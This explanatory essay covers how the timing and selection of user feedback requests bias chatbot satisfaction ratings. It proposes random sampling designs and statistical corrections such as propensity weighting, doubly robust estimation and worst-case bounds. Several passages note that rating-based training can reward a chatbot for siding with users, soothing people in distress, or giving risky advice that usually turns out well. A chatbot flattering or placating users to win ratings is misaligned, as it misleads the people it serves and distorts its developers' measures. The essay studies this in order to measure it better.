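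Crolic and colleagues attribute the effect of anger to disappointed expectations. In another of their experiments, people expected more of Jamie beforehand (5.50 out of 7) than of the plain chatbot (4.94), but afterwards judged that the two had done about equally well. The researchers argue that angry people are quicker to punish a company for falling short. When the chatbot solved the problem, its humanlike features did not significantly change angry people's ratings of the company.

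Raised expectations lowered the ratings here because people found out within minutes how little Jamie could do, whereas in the shopping simulations they led to high ratings because the customers had not yet discovered the truth.

The experiments provide weaker evidence about anger in general. The angry story described worse service, so some of the lower ratings may have been fair criticism of the company. The neutral story was also annoying. In a pretest, people rated how angry they expected each story to make them, and the neutral one scored 5.46 out of seven, compared with 6.06 for the angry one. The chatbots relied largely on menus, and people may react differently to current chatbots that can hold a conversation.

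Crolic and colleagues also analysed 461,689 sessions with a phone company's chatbot, of which customers rated 7.5%. Customers who used more angry words were slightly less likely to leave a rating, while those who sent more messages were more likely to. Angry customers are therefore not always over-represented in ratings.

People's expectations can also depend on whether they wanted to talk to an AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had chosen an AI and got one found it more empathetic than people who had chosen a human and got an AI. An AI judge found no difference in the empathy of the replies themselves. People who choose an AI may be easier for it to please, so the choice itself may not explain the whole gap.

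### Ratings per reply and per conversation

All these experiments asked for ratings at fixed points. No published experiment appears to have randomly varied when a chatbot asks its users for a rating, so nobody has directly measured how much timing affects ratings in ordinary chatbot use. The closest evidence comes from comparing ratings of single replies with ratings of whole conversations.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually collect a preference only on the last reply in a conversation, but sometimes on every reply. In that case, the conversation normally continues from the reply the person chose, so each choice also affects what the person rates next.

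*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) compared ratings given after every reply with ratings given at the end, and found that no method was best in every setting. A later review, *A Survey on Recent Advances in Conversational Data Generation* (2024), concludes that ratings per reply give more detail, while ratings per conversation better capture whether the conversation is coherent as a whole. For example, a chatbot that asks for the same order number three times may get an acceptable score for each question and a poor one for the conversation.

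Averaging the ratings of single replies may not reflect the user's overall opinion of a conversation. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) found that these averages correlated reasonably well with outside readers' ratings of whole conversations, but not with participants' ratings. Later replies also had more influence on the overall rating, as the peak-end rule would predict. The researchers suggest that participants forget earlier parts of the conversation, whereas readers can reread them. But outside workers had also rated the single replies, at least for the written conversations, so the mismatch could instead reflect differences between users and outsiders.

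Someone who rates a single reply also has to guess where it will lead. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) ranked pairs of replies by how simulated conversations went afterwards, then asked two people to judge 160 pairs for each of two tasks. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two people and the simulation scored 0.67 for emotional support and 0.59 for persuading someone to donate to charity. The researchers suggest that people could not foresee how the conversation would develop. The scores also reflect disagreements between the two people, so they do not isolate the effect of foresight.

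The timing of the judgement matters for clarifying questions, which Meta's thumbs data undervalued. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) delays the judgement by one turn. A simulated user answers the chatbot's question, receives its final reply, and then compares that reply with a direct answer given without asking. Ties go to the direct answer so that the chatbot does not learn to ask needless questions.

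Longer conversations may also make appearance less important. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 side-by-side votes on a French website for comparing chatbots. A one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after one turn, but only 7% higher odds when they voted after two or more. People chose how long to continue, and those who continued may have had different questions or cared more about the content, so the extra turns may not have caused the difference.

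### When a later rating is worse

A later rating is better only if the person has since learned something relevant and still remembers the advice. It is also the wrong measure if the goal is to find out how the conversation felt at the time.

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even if that was a matter of luck. Suppose a formal complaint gets a boiler repaired within a week in 70% of cases and a threatening letter in 50%, and tenants rate the advice they followed only by whether the repair happened. If a developer pairs one tenant who complained with one who sent a letter, their ratings will differ half the time. In 30% of the pairs that differ, the worse advice will get the better rating.

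With thousands of similar tenants, the averages would still be 70% and 50%, so this kind of luck adds noise without favouring either kind of advice. Rare disasters are a harder problem. Suppose risky investment advice leaves 95% of people slightly richer and costs the other 5% their savings, while cautious advice satisfies 90%. If everyone gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down a year later, the risky advice gets the higher score. More ratings won't correct this, because a thumbs-down doesn't record how much someone lost.

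Simulated hindsight can reduce the role of luck by running the same decision many times, whereas a real customer experiences it once. Liang and colleagues point out that a chatbot cannot raise its score by misleading the customer if the simulated outcome is unaffected by what the chatbot said. But the method depends on the quality of the simulation. When a smaller, less accurate model simulated the outcomes, the average benefit to customers fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. A simulator that wrongly predicts that threatening letters work will still reward a chatbot for recommending them.

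After several months, a customer may remember the TV better than the conversation about it, and give the chatbot a low rating because the remote control broke. Over shorter periods, opinions can be fairly stable. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), 62% of people who had just talked to a chatbot about a breakup reported a sudden insight. A week later, 56% of those who answered a follow-up survey still reported one, though people who had found the session useless may have been less likely to answer.

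People often never learn what would have happened if they had acted differently. Someone who refuses to apologise to a friend because a chatbot took their side may lose the friend, conclude that the friend was unreasonable all along, and rate the advice even higher than before.

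## Changing when and how feedback is requested

Waiting for the outcome is only one way to get a better rating. A company can also ask at random moments, keep a random sample apart from its other feedback, name the reply it wants rated, and record what was happening at the time. Each change helps with some of the six routes and leaves others open:

| Change | Request selection | Response selection | State effects | Information effects | Reactivity | Credit misassignment |
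|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moments | Removes | Remains | Averages over moods | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Separate random sample | Measures it in other feedback | Remains | Averages over moods | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Second request later | Remains | Can grow | Reduces | Reduces | Can grow | Can grow |
| Naming the reply | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains | Reduces |
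| Recording context | Helps correct | Helps correct in part | Helps detect | Remains | Remains | Remains |

### Random moments

If software decides at random whether to ask for feedback, how well the conversation went cannot affect the decision. *User satisfaction* describes a simple version used by Kapa, which supplies question-answering chatbots for other companies' websites. Each question a visitor asks has a 4% chance of bringing up a survey, and a visitor who gets one will not get another for 30 days.

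This method samples questions rather than people, so someone who asks one question has a 4% chance of seeing the survey, while someone who asks 25 has a 64% chance. That works if a company wants to know about the average question, but it over-represents heavy users if the company wants to know about the average person.

Google has used its Happiness Tracking Surveys in dozens of products. Müller and Sedley explain in *HaTS* (2014) that Google randomly divides a product's users into weekly groups and invites each group to take the survey during its week, while they are using the product. Nobody gets another invitation for 12 weeks, so at most about 8% of users can get one in any week. Frequent visitors are probably still over-represented, because they see the invitation more often.

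LinkedIn surveyed members selected at random when they took certain actions, such as applying for a job. Members who apply often would have more chances of being selected, so *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) recommends including only each member's first application of the month in the random draw. But the most active members tend to apply early, so most surveys go out in the first days of the month, when a single news event could affect the results.

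The software should also record the probability of each request. A company might ask for feedback after 1% of ordinary replies but 10% of refusals, to get enough ratings of refusals. With these probabilities recorded, the company can later give each rating of a refusal a tenth of the weight of a rating of an ordinary reply.

A random sample represents only the people who could have been picked. Epic Games asks randomly chosen players to rate a game after a session, but only if they have played it for more than two hours (Epic Games, 2022). Like Steam's prompt, this rule leaves out players who gave up early. Chen and colleagues point out that a store could also ask people who have recently stopped playing.

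Some exclusions can create the bias they are meant to prevent. Code in Chromium (2023), the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, withholds surveys if the browser's last session ended in a crash, to avoid "biasing survey results". This is reasonable for a survey about the settings page. But if the survey is meant to measure satisfaction with Chrome, crashes are part of what people should be rating, and if a new version crashed twice as often, the rule would exclude more of its unhappy users.

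### A random sample kept apart

A company can keep its thumbs buttons and triggered surveys and add a small random sample whose ratings it never mixes with the others. For the hypothetical chatbot described earlier, a random sample of a few hundred users would give about 70% if everyone answered, which would be enough to show that the scores of 90% and 44% were both wrong.

Social media platforms use random surveys in a similar way, because a small share of users produces most of the likes and comments. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey et al., 2024) reports on a workshop where five of seven platforms said they used surveys about individual posts or videos. Several had trained models on the answers to predict how other users would respond. One platform's predictions were a poor substitute for asking users, since they typically correlated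 with real answers at only about 0.2.

People who respond to a randomly sent feedback request are not a random sample of those asked. About 0.6% of LinkedIn members responded to a survey in its mobile app. In the United States, members who were actively looking for a job were six times as likely to respond as those who were not. Their net promoter score, which is the percentage of people who would readily recommend a product minus the percentage who would not, was also 22 points higher.

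### A second request after a delay

A week after her argument with the chatbot, the tenant knows whether the inspector came, and she is no longer cold. Asking her for feedback again then can reduce information effects and state effects. But she may have forgotten some of the advice, and she may give the chatbot credit for the inspector's work.

Jung and colleagues found that reminders backfire if they arrive before the time when customers, on average, would have written a review anyway. They also cite a review-collection company that recommends waiting seven to 30 days after delivery, depending on the industry. A chatbot answers many kinds of questions, so its developer could set the delay by topic, such as one day for a recipe and a month for a job application. Simulated hindsight can replace the wait only if the simulation is accurate.

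The company should send the second request to everyone it selected, including people who ignored the first. It should also send it to some people who never got the first, to test whether giving one rating affects the next. With 1,000 answers from each group and satisfaction around 70%, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about four percentage points.

### Wording and answer options

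Cunningham and colleagues give the example of someone who likes a photo of a celebrity at the Grammy awards. The like could be for the awards, the celebrity or her dress. A thumbs-up at the end of a chat is similarly ambiguous, but a request that highlights one reply and asks "How helpful was this reply?" is clearer.

This reduces credit misassignment without removing it. Someone who has enjoyed an hour of role-play may still rate the highlighted reply generously.

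The invitation can affect who responds. Google's invitation says "Help us improve", followed by the product's name. Müller and Sedley chose this wording to encourage everyone to answer, not just people who want to complain or praise. The survey then asks how "satisfied or dissatisfied" people are overall, before asking about details that could influence the answer.

The answer options also affect how people rate. Hosseinkashi, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Meeting Effectiveness and Inclusiveness*, surveyed people at the end of online work meetings, and 82% of respondents gave the meeting five stars for effectiveness. The researchers then emailed 2,000 employees one of two surveys, one using stars and the other using five labels from "Not Effective" to "Very Effective", four of them favourable. Answers varied much more with the labels. Entropy, a measure of this variety, was 2.07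 bits with the labels and 1.44 with the stars, on a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 2.32 (all five answers are equally common).

The labels may let people express a mild complaint without seeming to disparage a colleague, though the greater variety in answers does not prove that they were more accurate. A company that switches from stars to labels cannot compare its new scores directly with the old ones.

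### Recording the context

A rating is easier to interpret if the company knows whether the task succeeded, the chatbot refused, or the user showed signs of distress. The company needs the same facts about unrated sessions. Otherwise it might learn that 5% of its ratings followed a refusal, but not whether refusals were over-represented among rated sessions.

The log should also cover requests that went unanswered or were never shown. Firefox records when a survey appears and when the user closes it, and sends this record even if the user ignores the survey, according to Mozilla's *“heartbeat” ping*. Chrome's code counts how often it withholds a survey for each reason, such as a recent crash or no internet connection. With such records, a company can distinguish people who declined to answer from people who never saw the question.

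Recording context allows the company to correct for some differences between rated and unrated sessions, as the next section explains, but it does not change any rating. The records can also be wrong. Software might label the tenant's session a failure because it ended in an argument, even though the advice got her boiler repaired.

### A request design for a chatbot

These methods can work together. The following design is for a hypothetical chatbot with four million sessions every four weeks:

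| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Sessions selected | 1%, by a random draw when the session begins |
| First request | After a randomly chosen reply from the first to the tenth, or after ten quiet minutes if the conversation stops sooner |
| Questions | Satisfaction with the conversation so far, then the helpfulness of one highlighted reply |
| Second request | Seven days later, to everyone selected, whether or not they answered |
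| Limit | One selected session per person in 90 days |
| Exception | No request if the user shows signs of acute distress |
| Log for every session | Probability of selection, model version, topic, length, task outcome, refusal and signs of distress |
| Log for every request | When it appeared, which reply it highlighted, and whether the user answered, closed or ignored it, or the reason for withholding it |

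The software makes both random draws before the conversation starts, so neither can depend on how it goes. The tenant might get the request after her second reply, while she is still pleased with the advice, or later, during the argument. Over thousands of sessions, arguments appear about as often in the sample as in ordinary use.

The first request measures satisfaction partway through longer conversations, so it misses anything that goes wrong after the tenth reply. The second covers the whole conversation. It includes the same satisfaction question, plus questions about whether the person followed the advice and how things turned out, with "too early to say" as an option.

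The limit slightly changes whose sessions get into the sample. Without it, someone with 100 sessions in 90 days would get one request on average. With it, they have a 63% chance of getting one request and no chance of a second. The log should record a selection probability of zero for sessions during the waiting period so that the company can adjust for this later.

### How many answers the design needs

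To estimate a satisfaction rate *q* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, a company needs about this many random answers:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times q(1-q)}{m^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}017$$

The figures are for a rate of 70% and a margin of error of two percentage points. Google often aims for fewer answers, about 400 for a margin of five points or 1,000 for three.

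If 5% of people respond, the company has to send about 40,000 requests, which is the 1% of sessions in the design. At a 40% response rate, about 5,000 requests would be enough, or one session in 800. At LinkedIn's 0.6%, it would need about 336,000. Estimating the difference between two models to within two points takes more answers, about 4,000 for each model.

The stated margin covers only chance variation. If 4.5% of satisfied users and 6.2% of dissatisfied users respond, for an overall rate of 5%, the expected score is 63%. This is seven points too low, an error more than three times the stated margin.

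A higher response rate limits how large such an error can be. If 40% of people respond and 70% of them are satisfied, true satisfaction must be between 28% (if everyone else is dissatisfied) and 88% (if everyone else is satisfied). If only 5% respond and 70% of them are satisfied, the range is 3.5% to 98.5%. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* acknowledges that its researchers could not tell how much bias remained after their corrections without finding another way to reach the people who had not responded. A chatbot company could try this by phoning or paying a few hundred randomly chosen people who ignored both requests.

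### Separate samples for level and change

The design provides about 70 answers a day, so its daily margin of error is about 11 points. A five-point drop after a bad update could easily go unnoticed for days. If users click the thumbs buttons in 1.6% of sessions, as in the earlier example, the company gets about 2,300 clicks a day, with a margin of about two points.

Chen and colleagues suggest that stores such as Steam could use all reviews to report a product's overall rating, but only voluntary reviews to report recent changes. A chatbot developer could similarly use the random sample to estimate overall ratings and thumbs data to detect sudden changes.

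Chen and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis, and nobody has tested it. In its favour, voluntary reviews on Steam responded more strongly than prompted ones when opinion of a game worsened, although the number of prompted reviews may have compensated for their weaker response. People could also try to manipulate a score based only on voluntary reviews, and who writes those reviews may change over time. With thumbs data, a sudden fall might mean that the chatbot got worse or that a redesigned button attracted more complaints, and the random sample would need days or weeks to show which.

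Chen and colleagues also call for an experiment that randomises which players a store asks for feedback and when. The same experiment with chatbot users would provide the direct evidence on timing that is still missing.

### Interruptions and survey fatigue

Random requests will sometimes arrive when a user is busy, which can be associated with either lower or higher ratings. Hosseinkashi and colleagues found that people whose next meeting started within five minutes were slightly less likely to answer and gave lower ratings. People with many meetings that day were also less likely to answer, but more likely to give five stars.

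Google avoids pop-ups that block the page because they interrupt people's work and are often annoying. It uses a link or banner instead, but Müller and Sedley admit that many users may overlook it, which could add to response selection. Google later put smiley faces on the satisfaction scale so that more people would notice and answer the survey. *To Smiley, Or Not To Smiley?* describes research into how people interpret the faces, since images can affect answers as well as response rates.

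LinkedIn measured how surveys affected its business by comparing members who got one with members who did not. The surveys consistently lowered its business metrics in the short term, but the effect later disappeared if the company waited long enough between surveys. The chatbot design allows the same test because it doesn't ask for feedback in 99% of sessions. The chatbot company can compare how often people selected for a feedback request come back with how often unselected people do.

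People who see a survey too often may stop reading it. As the meeting survey continued, fewer people answered, and a larger share of those who did gave four or five stars. Among people who had seen it a similar number of times, top marks on both questions were 1.6% less common once seven days had passed since the last survey. This supports a waiting period, but the effect is small, and it doesn't show how long the wait should be. LinkedIn allowed one event survey per member in 30 days, while Chrome normally waits 180 days between surveys.

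Very quick answers may be another sign of fatigue. When Hosseinkashi and colleagues removed surveys finished in under four seconds, the share with five stars on both questions fell by 14 percentage points. Some people who answered that fast may have liked the meeting and known it at once, so a company should record response times before deciding whether to discard answers.

### Privacy of linked requests

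A company that asks for feedback a week after a conversation has to keep a record of who had it. An email with the subject "How did your complaint about your landlord go?" could reveal a tenant's problem to anyone who shares her inbox. A safer email would say only that a short survey is waiting, and the survey would show the advice after she signs in.

The company can also limit what its survey provider learns. Mozilla's *Accessing Heartbeat data* describes a provider that never receives the identifier Firefox uses for its usage data, but can receive a different one that lets Mozilla match the answers to that data. This protects people from the provider but not from Mozilla, so a chatbot company should also delete the link once the second survey closes.

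Logging broad labels, such as "housing" or "refusal", reveals less than logging a full transcript. But a record that someone showed signs of distress is sensitive even without the conversation, and people should be able to refuse this logging. Those who refuse may differ from those who agree, which is another source of response selection.

### Asking people in distress

There appears to be no direct evidence on how a rating request affects someone in acute distress who is talking to a chatbot. The request could interrupt them at a dangerous moment or make the conversation seem like customer service. Their rating would also be hard to interpret, and training on it could reward a chatbot for soothing people when it should direct them to help.

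Leaving out users in acute distress can also hide harm to them. Suppose 2% of sessions involve acute distress, and 40% of those users are satisfied, compared with 70.6% of everyone else. Excluding them raises the overall score only from 70% to 70.6%. If an update then lowers their satisfaction to 10%, the score stays at 70.6%, and the company misses the drop among the people whom bad advice could harm most.

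The risk of harm is a good enough reason not to interrupt them. The thumbs buttons can stay, because users can ignore them. A company could send the later request only to people who had agreed to follow-ups beforehand. It could also have trained reviewers read conversations that users have agreed to share for research. Neither group would be a random sample, so the company should report what it learns from them separately.

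The exception also needs a narrow definition. Software that mistakes anger for distress would withhold requests from people like the tenant, who is cold and annoyed but able to answer a question. The company's score would then rise because it stopped asking dissatisfied users, much as Chrome's surveys skip people after a crash. Publishing the share of requests withheld for each model would help outsiders notice this.

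## Correcting ratings after they are collected

A company with a year of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can still change how much each one counts, even though it can't go back and ask for ratings at random moments.

### Inverse propensity weighting

Inverse propensity weighting gives more weight to ratings from sessions that were unlikely to get one. If a certain kind of session yields a rating 1% of the time, each of those ratings has to stand for 100 sessions. The estimated average satisfaction is

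$$\hat{Y}_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{R_i Y_i}{p_i}$$

Here *N* is the number of sessions, and *R* is 1 if a session has a rating and 0 if not. As before, *Y* is 1 for a satisfied user and 0 for a dissatisfied one, and *p* is the response propensity.

In the example of 1,000 chatbot sessions, 1% of satisfied users and 3% of dissatisfied users press the button, leaving 7 thumbs up and 9 thumbs down. Each thumbs-up gets a weight of 100 and each thumbs-down a weight of about 33. The 16 ratings then stand for 700 satisfied and 300 dissatisfied users, which gives the correct satisfaction rate of 70%.

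Large weights make the estimate unstable. One extra thumbs-up would raise it to 80%, and four would raise it to an impossible 110%. A common fix is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by *N*, as *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) does. One extra thumbs-up then raises the estimate only to 73%. This version has a small bias but usually varies less.

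The calculation gives the right answer because the example uses the true propensities. A real company can count how often its users click, but it can't work out how often *satisfied* users click without knowing how many of the users who didn't click were satisfied.

### What recorded context misses

Companies therefore tend to estimate propensities from what their logs record. If the logs show only how each session ended, 100,000 sessions give these results:

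| How the session ended | Sessions | Ratings | Weight of each rating | Estimated satisfied users | True satisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 60,000 | 720 | 83 | 45,000 | 54,000 |
| Unresolved | 30,000 | 600 | 50 | 7,500 | 15,000 |
| Conflict | 10,000 | 280 | 36 | 357 | 1,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,600 | | 52,857 | 70,000 |

As in the earlier example, the estimate rises only from 44% to 53%, because satisfaction affects who clicks. After a successful session, every rating gets a weight of 83, but a thumbs-up should get 100 and a thumbs-down 33. Dissatisfied users in those sessions therefore count two and a half times as much as they should.

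Better logs help only to the extent that they predict satisfaction. Suppose the company found a signal that sorted sessions into 70,000 in which 97% of users were satisfied and 30,000 in which 7% were. Few real signals are that accurate, and the weighted estimate would still be 65%, below the true rate of 70%.

Weighting can make an estimate worse. Suppose the app makes the button more prominent after a success, which triples everyone's click rate in those sessions. The raw score is 59%, because the extra ratings from successful sessions partly offset the extra clicks from dissatisfied users. Weighting by how sessions ended corrects for the extra ratings from successful sessions but not for the extra clicks from dissatisfied users, so the estimate falls back to 53%.

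In spring 2020, Norway's national statistics agency surveyed adults, and about 47% of those invited online completed the survey. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) compares participants with non-participants using government records of the earnings and employment of everyone invited. Adjusting for many recorded characteristics did little to reduce the differences between the two groups, and some widely used weighting methods increased the bias. This evidence is strong because the researchers had the true figures even for people who never answered, but it concerns jobs and earnings rather than satisfaction.

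### Doubly robust estimation

A company can predict missing ratings instead of weighting the ones it collected. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) did this with a model that inferred ratings from the logs of a customer service chat. The predictions suggested that customers who left no rating had probably had worse experiences than those who left one. But such a model learns from rated chats, so it can overlook the annoyance of customers who write politely and never leave a rating.

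Doubly robust estimation combines predictions and weights:

$$\hat{Y}_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[m_i + \frac{R_i}{p_i}\,(Y_i - m_i)\right]$$

The prediction for each session is *m*. Where a session has a rating, the formula measures the prediction's error and uses the weights to correct for it in similar sessions without ratings. The usual guarantee is that, with enough data, the estimate will be right if either the predictions or the propensities are right.

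Suppose the company knows the true propensities but predicts 50% for every session. Each of the 7 thumbs up is 0.5 above its prediction and has a weight of 100, so together they add 350. Each of the 9 thumbs down is 0.5 below its prediction and has a weight of about 33, so together they subtract 150. The net correction of 200, divided by 1,000 sessions, raises the estimate from 50% to 70%.

The guarantee assumes that recorded facts explain which ratings are missing. If they don't, even accurate predictions may not help. Suppose the company uses the true satisfaction rates for the three endings, 90%, 50% and 10%, as its predictions, but estimates propensities from its logs. The formula treats the difference between the predictions and the clicks as prediction error and returns 53%, as it would whatever the company had predicted for each ending.

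### Randomised invitations

To learn how satisfaction affects whether people respond, a company needs an instrument, meaning something that changes who responds without changing how satisfied they are. *On Doubly Robust Estimation with Nonignorable Missing Data Using Instrumental Variables* (2023) uses interviewers' experience as an instrument in a household survey in Botswana. About 19% of the adults contacted had no final HIV status on record, mainly because they refused a test. An experienced interviewer may persuade more people to take the test but can't change whether they have HIV.

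A company can create its own instrument by randomly giving some people a stronger invitation. Bailey (2025), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, sets out a model for this, which without background characteristics is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_Z Z + \gamma_Y Y$$

*Z* is 1 for people who get the stronger invitation and 0 for the rest. The coefficient γ_Z measures the increase in responses from the stronger invitation, γ_Y measures the increase from greater satisfaction, and γ_0 sets the baseline.

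Suppose a company emails a survey to two random groups of 1,000 users and offers one group a reward. In each group, 700 users are satisfied, but the company doesn't know that.

| Invitation | Satisfied people who answer | Dissatisfied people who answer | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 175 | 150 | 54% |
| With a reward | 350 | 225 | 61% |

If satisfaction did not affect who responds, the two scores would differ only by chance. The seven-point gap shows a bias, and the rise in the score as more people answer suggests that users who still haven't answered are even more satisfied.

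To get an estimate, the company assumes the reward multiplies the odds of answering by the same factor for satisfied and dissatisfied users. Under that assumption, only a split of 700 satisfied and 300 dissatisfied users fits both rows, and the factor is three.

The answers cannot show whether that assumption is true. The same table would result if only 600 users in each group were satisfied and the reward multiplied the odds of answering by 3.4 for satisfied users and 2.1 for dissatisfied ones. The model's estimate would still be 70%. Bailey warns that an instrument of this kind can give a worse estimate than ordinary weighting.

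Bailey applied the method to a 2019 survey of 3,573 US adults. Half got the usual political questions, and the other half could first choose a topic from politics, sports, movies and health. In the second group, only those who chose politics counted as respondents, so the response rate was 22%, compared with 61% in the first group. Before any correction, 77% of respondents said they were "absolutely certain" to vote in the next elections. Conventional weighting lowered this to 75%, and the models that used the instrument lowered it to around 57%, which is closer to typical turnout in midterm elections.

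The direction of that correction is plausible, since surveys usually overstate turnout. Its size is less certain, because a menu that includes sports and movies probably puts off nonvoters more than voters, which would violate the assumption and exaggerate the correction. A reward would be a more neutral instrument for a satisfaction survey, as long as it doesn't make people rate more generously out of gratitude. The Norwegian survey offered some people a chance to win a prepaid card, and this did not appear to change their answers.

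Those incentives raised participation from 46% with no incentive to 52% with the highest, but the people they added were even less like the non-participants than those who took part for a smaller incentive or none. Reminder emails shifted the mix of participants in the opposite direction. Dutz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing non-participants who saw the invitation and declined from those who never saw it. The two groups differed from participants in opposite ways, so models that placed everyone on a single scale of willingness to participate often gave wrong answers.

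Their own model, which treats the two kinds separately, came closer to the government records. It is the most promising of these methods, but they developed it after seeing other methods fail on the same survey, so it needs to be tested on new data.

This approach works poorly for thumbs buttons because so few people click them. If a brighter button doubled the odds of a click in the chatbot example, the expected score would move only from 43.8% to 44.2%. A company would need roughly 80,000 ratings in each group to distinguish that change from chance.

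### Following up silent users

A more direct option is to pick a random sample of the users who stayed silent and try hard to get their answers. In the chatbot example, 984 of the 1,000 users left no rating, and about 70% of those were satisfied. If the company sampled 200 of the silent users and all of them answered, it could expect about 141 to be satisfied. Weighting these answers and the 16 original ratings by the size of the group each represents gives an estimate of 70% satisfaction, with a margin of error of about six points.

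This requires no assumption about why people were silent, as long as everyone in the follow-up sample answers, but in practice many won't. Bailey notes that even academic surveys that collect responses for months struggle to reach a response rate of 40%. If half of the satisfied people and three-quarters of the dissatisfied ones answer, the expected estimate is 61%. A follow-up that raises the response rate without reaching everyone can still serve as a randomised instrument, but that requires the same assumption about equal effects.

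A cheaper method compares people who answered early with people who answered late. *A Survey Selection Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) extrapolates from the difference between these groups to the people who never answered. In the US hospital survey, where late responders gave fewer top ratings, this would suggest that patients who never answered were even less satisfied. The method assumes that people who never answer are a more extreme version of late responders, and it fails if they aren't. The Norwegian results give reason for caution, because extrapolating from the trend across reminders would have moved the estimate in a different direction from extrapolating from the trend across incentives.

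### Worst-case bounds

A company can also decline to guess and report the range that its data allow. Let *f* be the share of people who answered and *q* the share of those who were satisfied. True satisfaction then lies between

$$fq \quad\text{and}\quad fq + (1-f)$$

The satisfaction rate would be lowest if every silent user were dissatisfied and highest if every one were satisfied. With 7 thumbs up, 9 thumbs down and 984 silent sessions, the true rate is between 0.7% and 99.1%. The width of this range equals the share of sessions without a rating, 98.4%.

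According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried such bounds for surveys in 1953 but gave them up because they were often very wide. The economist Charles Manski began the formal study of the approach in 1989 (*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, 2026).

Bounds are more useful with a random request and a high response rate. If 60% of the people asked respond and 70% of those are satisfied, the true rate is between 42% and 82%, before allowing for chance. A company can narrow this range by adding assumptions. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each one contributes, as in this table:

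| Assumption about people who did not answer | Range for overall satisfaction |
|---|---|
| None | 42% to 82% |
| No more satisfied than those who answered | 42% to 70% |
| Within 20 percentage points of those who answered | 62% to 78% |
| Exactly as satisfied as those who answered | 70% |

The same approach works for the button if the company is willing to assume a limit on how much click rates differ between satisfied and dissatisfied users. If dissatisfied users are between one and five times as likely to click as satisfied ones, the 16 ratings imply a true satisfaction rate between 44% and 80%. If the ratio is between two and four, the range is 61% to 76%. A range shows uncertainty that a single corrected score hides, but the company still has to justify the ratios it assumes. In the Norwegian survey, the worst-case bounds were correct but wide, and adding some assumptions that seemed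 weak led to badly wrong conclusions.

Worst-case bounds rarely show which of two models is better. If 60% of each model's users respond, and 70% of respondents are satisfied with model A and 74% with model B, the difference among all users could be anywhere from 38 points in favour of A to 42 points in favour of B.

### Ratings of randomly chosen songs and coats

Online services that recommend songs or films have long had the same problem, because people mostly rate what they choose to hear or watch. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2006 study of people who used Yahoo's LaunchCast internet radio. Each user rated ten songs picked at random from a list of 1,000. The researchers compared these ratings with those that 5,400 of the users had given while listening normally.

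The random songs received far fewer four- and five-star ratings. From the two sets of ratings, the researchers estimated how likely a song was to get a rating in normal use, depending on how much the user liked it:

| Stars the user would give | Chance of a rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 22.5% |

People were 16 times as likely to rate a song they loved as one they hated. When the same person had rated the same song twice, the ratings mostly agreed, so the difference came mainly from which songs people rated, not from changes of mind.

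Users' choices about which songs to rate and the station's choices about which songs to play probably both skewed the ratings. About 65% of users said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it, and 78% said they "very often" rated songs they hated, compared with 37% for songs they felt neutral about. If these reports are accurate, one-star ratings were rare mainly because the station learned users' tastes and seldom played songs they disliked, so much of the bias came from which songs users had a chance to rate. The equivalent for a chatbot is bias from which moments in a conversation offer a chance to rate.

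Marlin and colleagues then trained models on the normal ratings and tested them on the random ones. A model that ignored the missing ratings was off by 1.21 stars on average, while one that used the chances in the table was off by 0.71. The researchers estimated those chances from random ratings by just 400 other users. When they used the estimates only as a starting point and let the chances change during training, the model improved much less. It tended to treat nearly all the missing ratings as two stars.

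Schnabel and colleagues tested propensity weighting on the same Yahoo data. They estimated the propensity for each star rating *r* as

$$P(\text{rated}\mid Y=r) = \frac{P(Y=r\mid \text{rated})\,P(\text{rated})}{P(Y=r)}$$

Both terms in the numerator can be estimated from ratings collected in normal use, but the denominator, the share of *all* songs that users would give *r* stars, has to be estimated from ratings of randomly chosen songs. The researchers set aside 5% of those ratings to estimate it and tested on the rest. Weighting cut the mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings) from 1.891 to 0.989.

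They also asked 290 online workers to shop for a coat, then rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 picked at random. This time they estimated propensities from recorded facts, such as the shopper's age group and the coat's colour, without using random ratings. The error fell only from 1.202 to 1.093. We would expect a smaller gain if the recorded facts captured only part of the selection, but the two tests differ in too many ways to establish the cause.

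The formula would also work for the chatbot. If a random sample shows that 70% of users are satisfied, the propensity for satisfied users is 0.4375 × 1.6% / 0.70, or 1%, and the same calculation gives 3% for dissatisfied users. The company would already know overall satisfaction from the random sample, but the propensities would let it reuse its much larger collection of clicks, for instance to compare topics or train a reward model. This assumes that dissatisfied users are three times as likely to click on every topic, which the company could check with a larger random sample.

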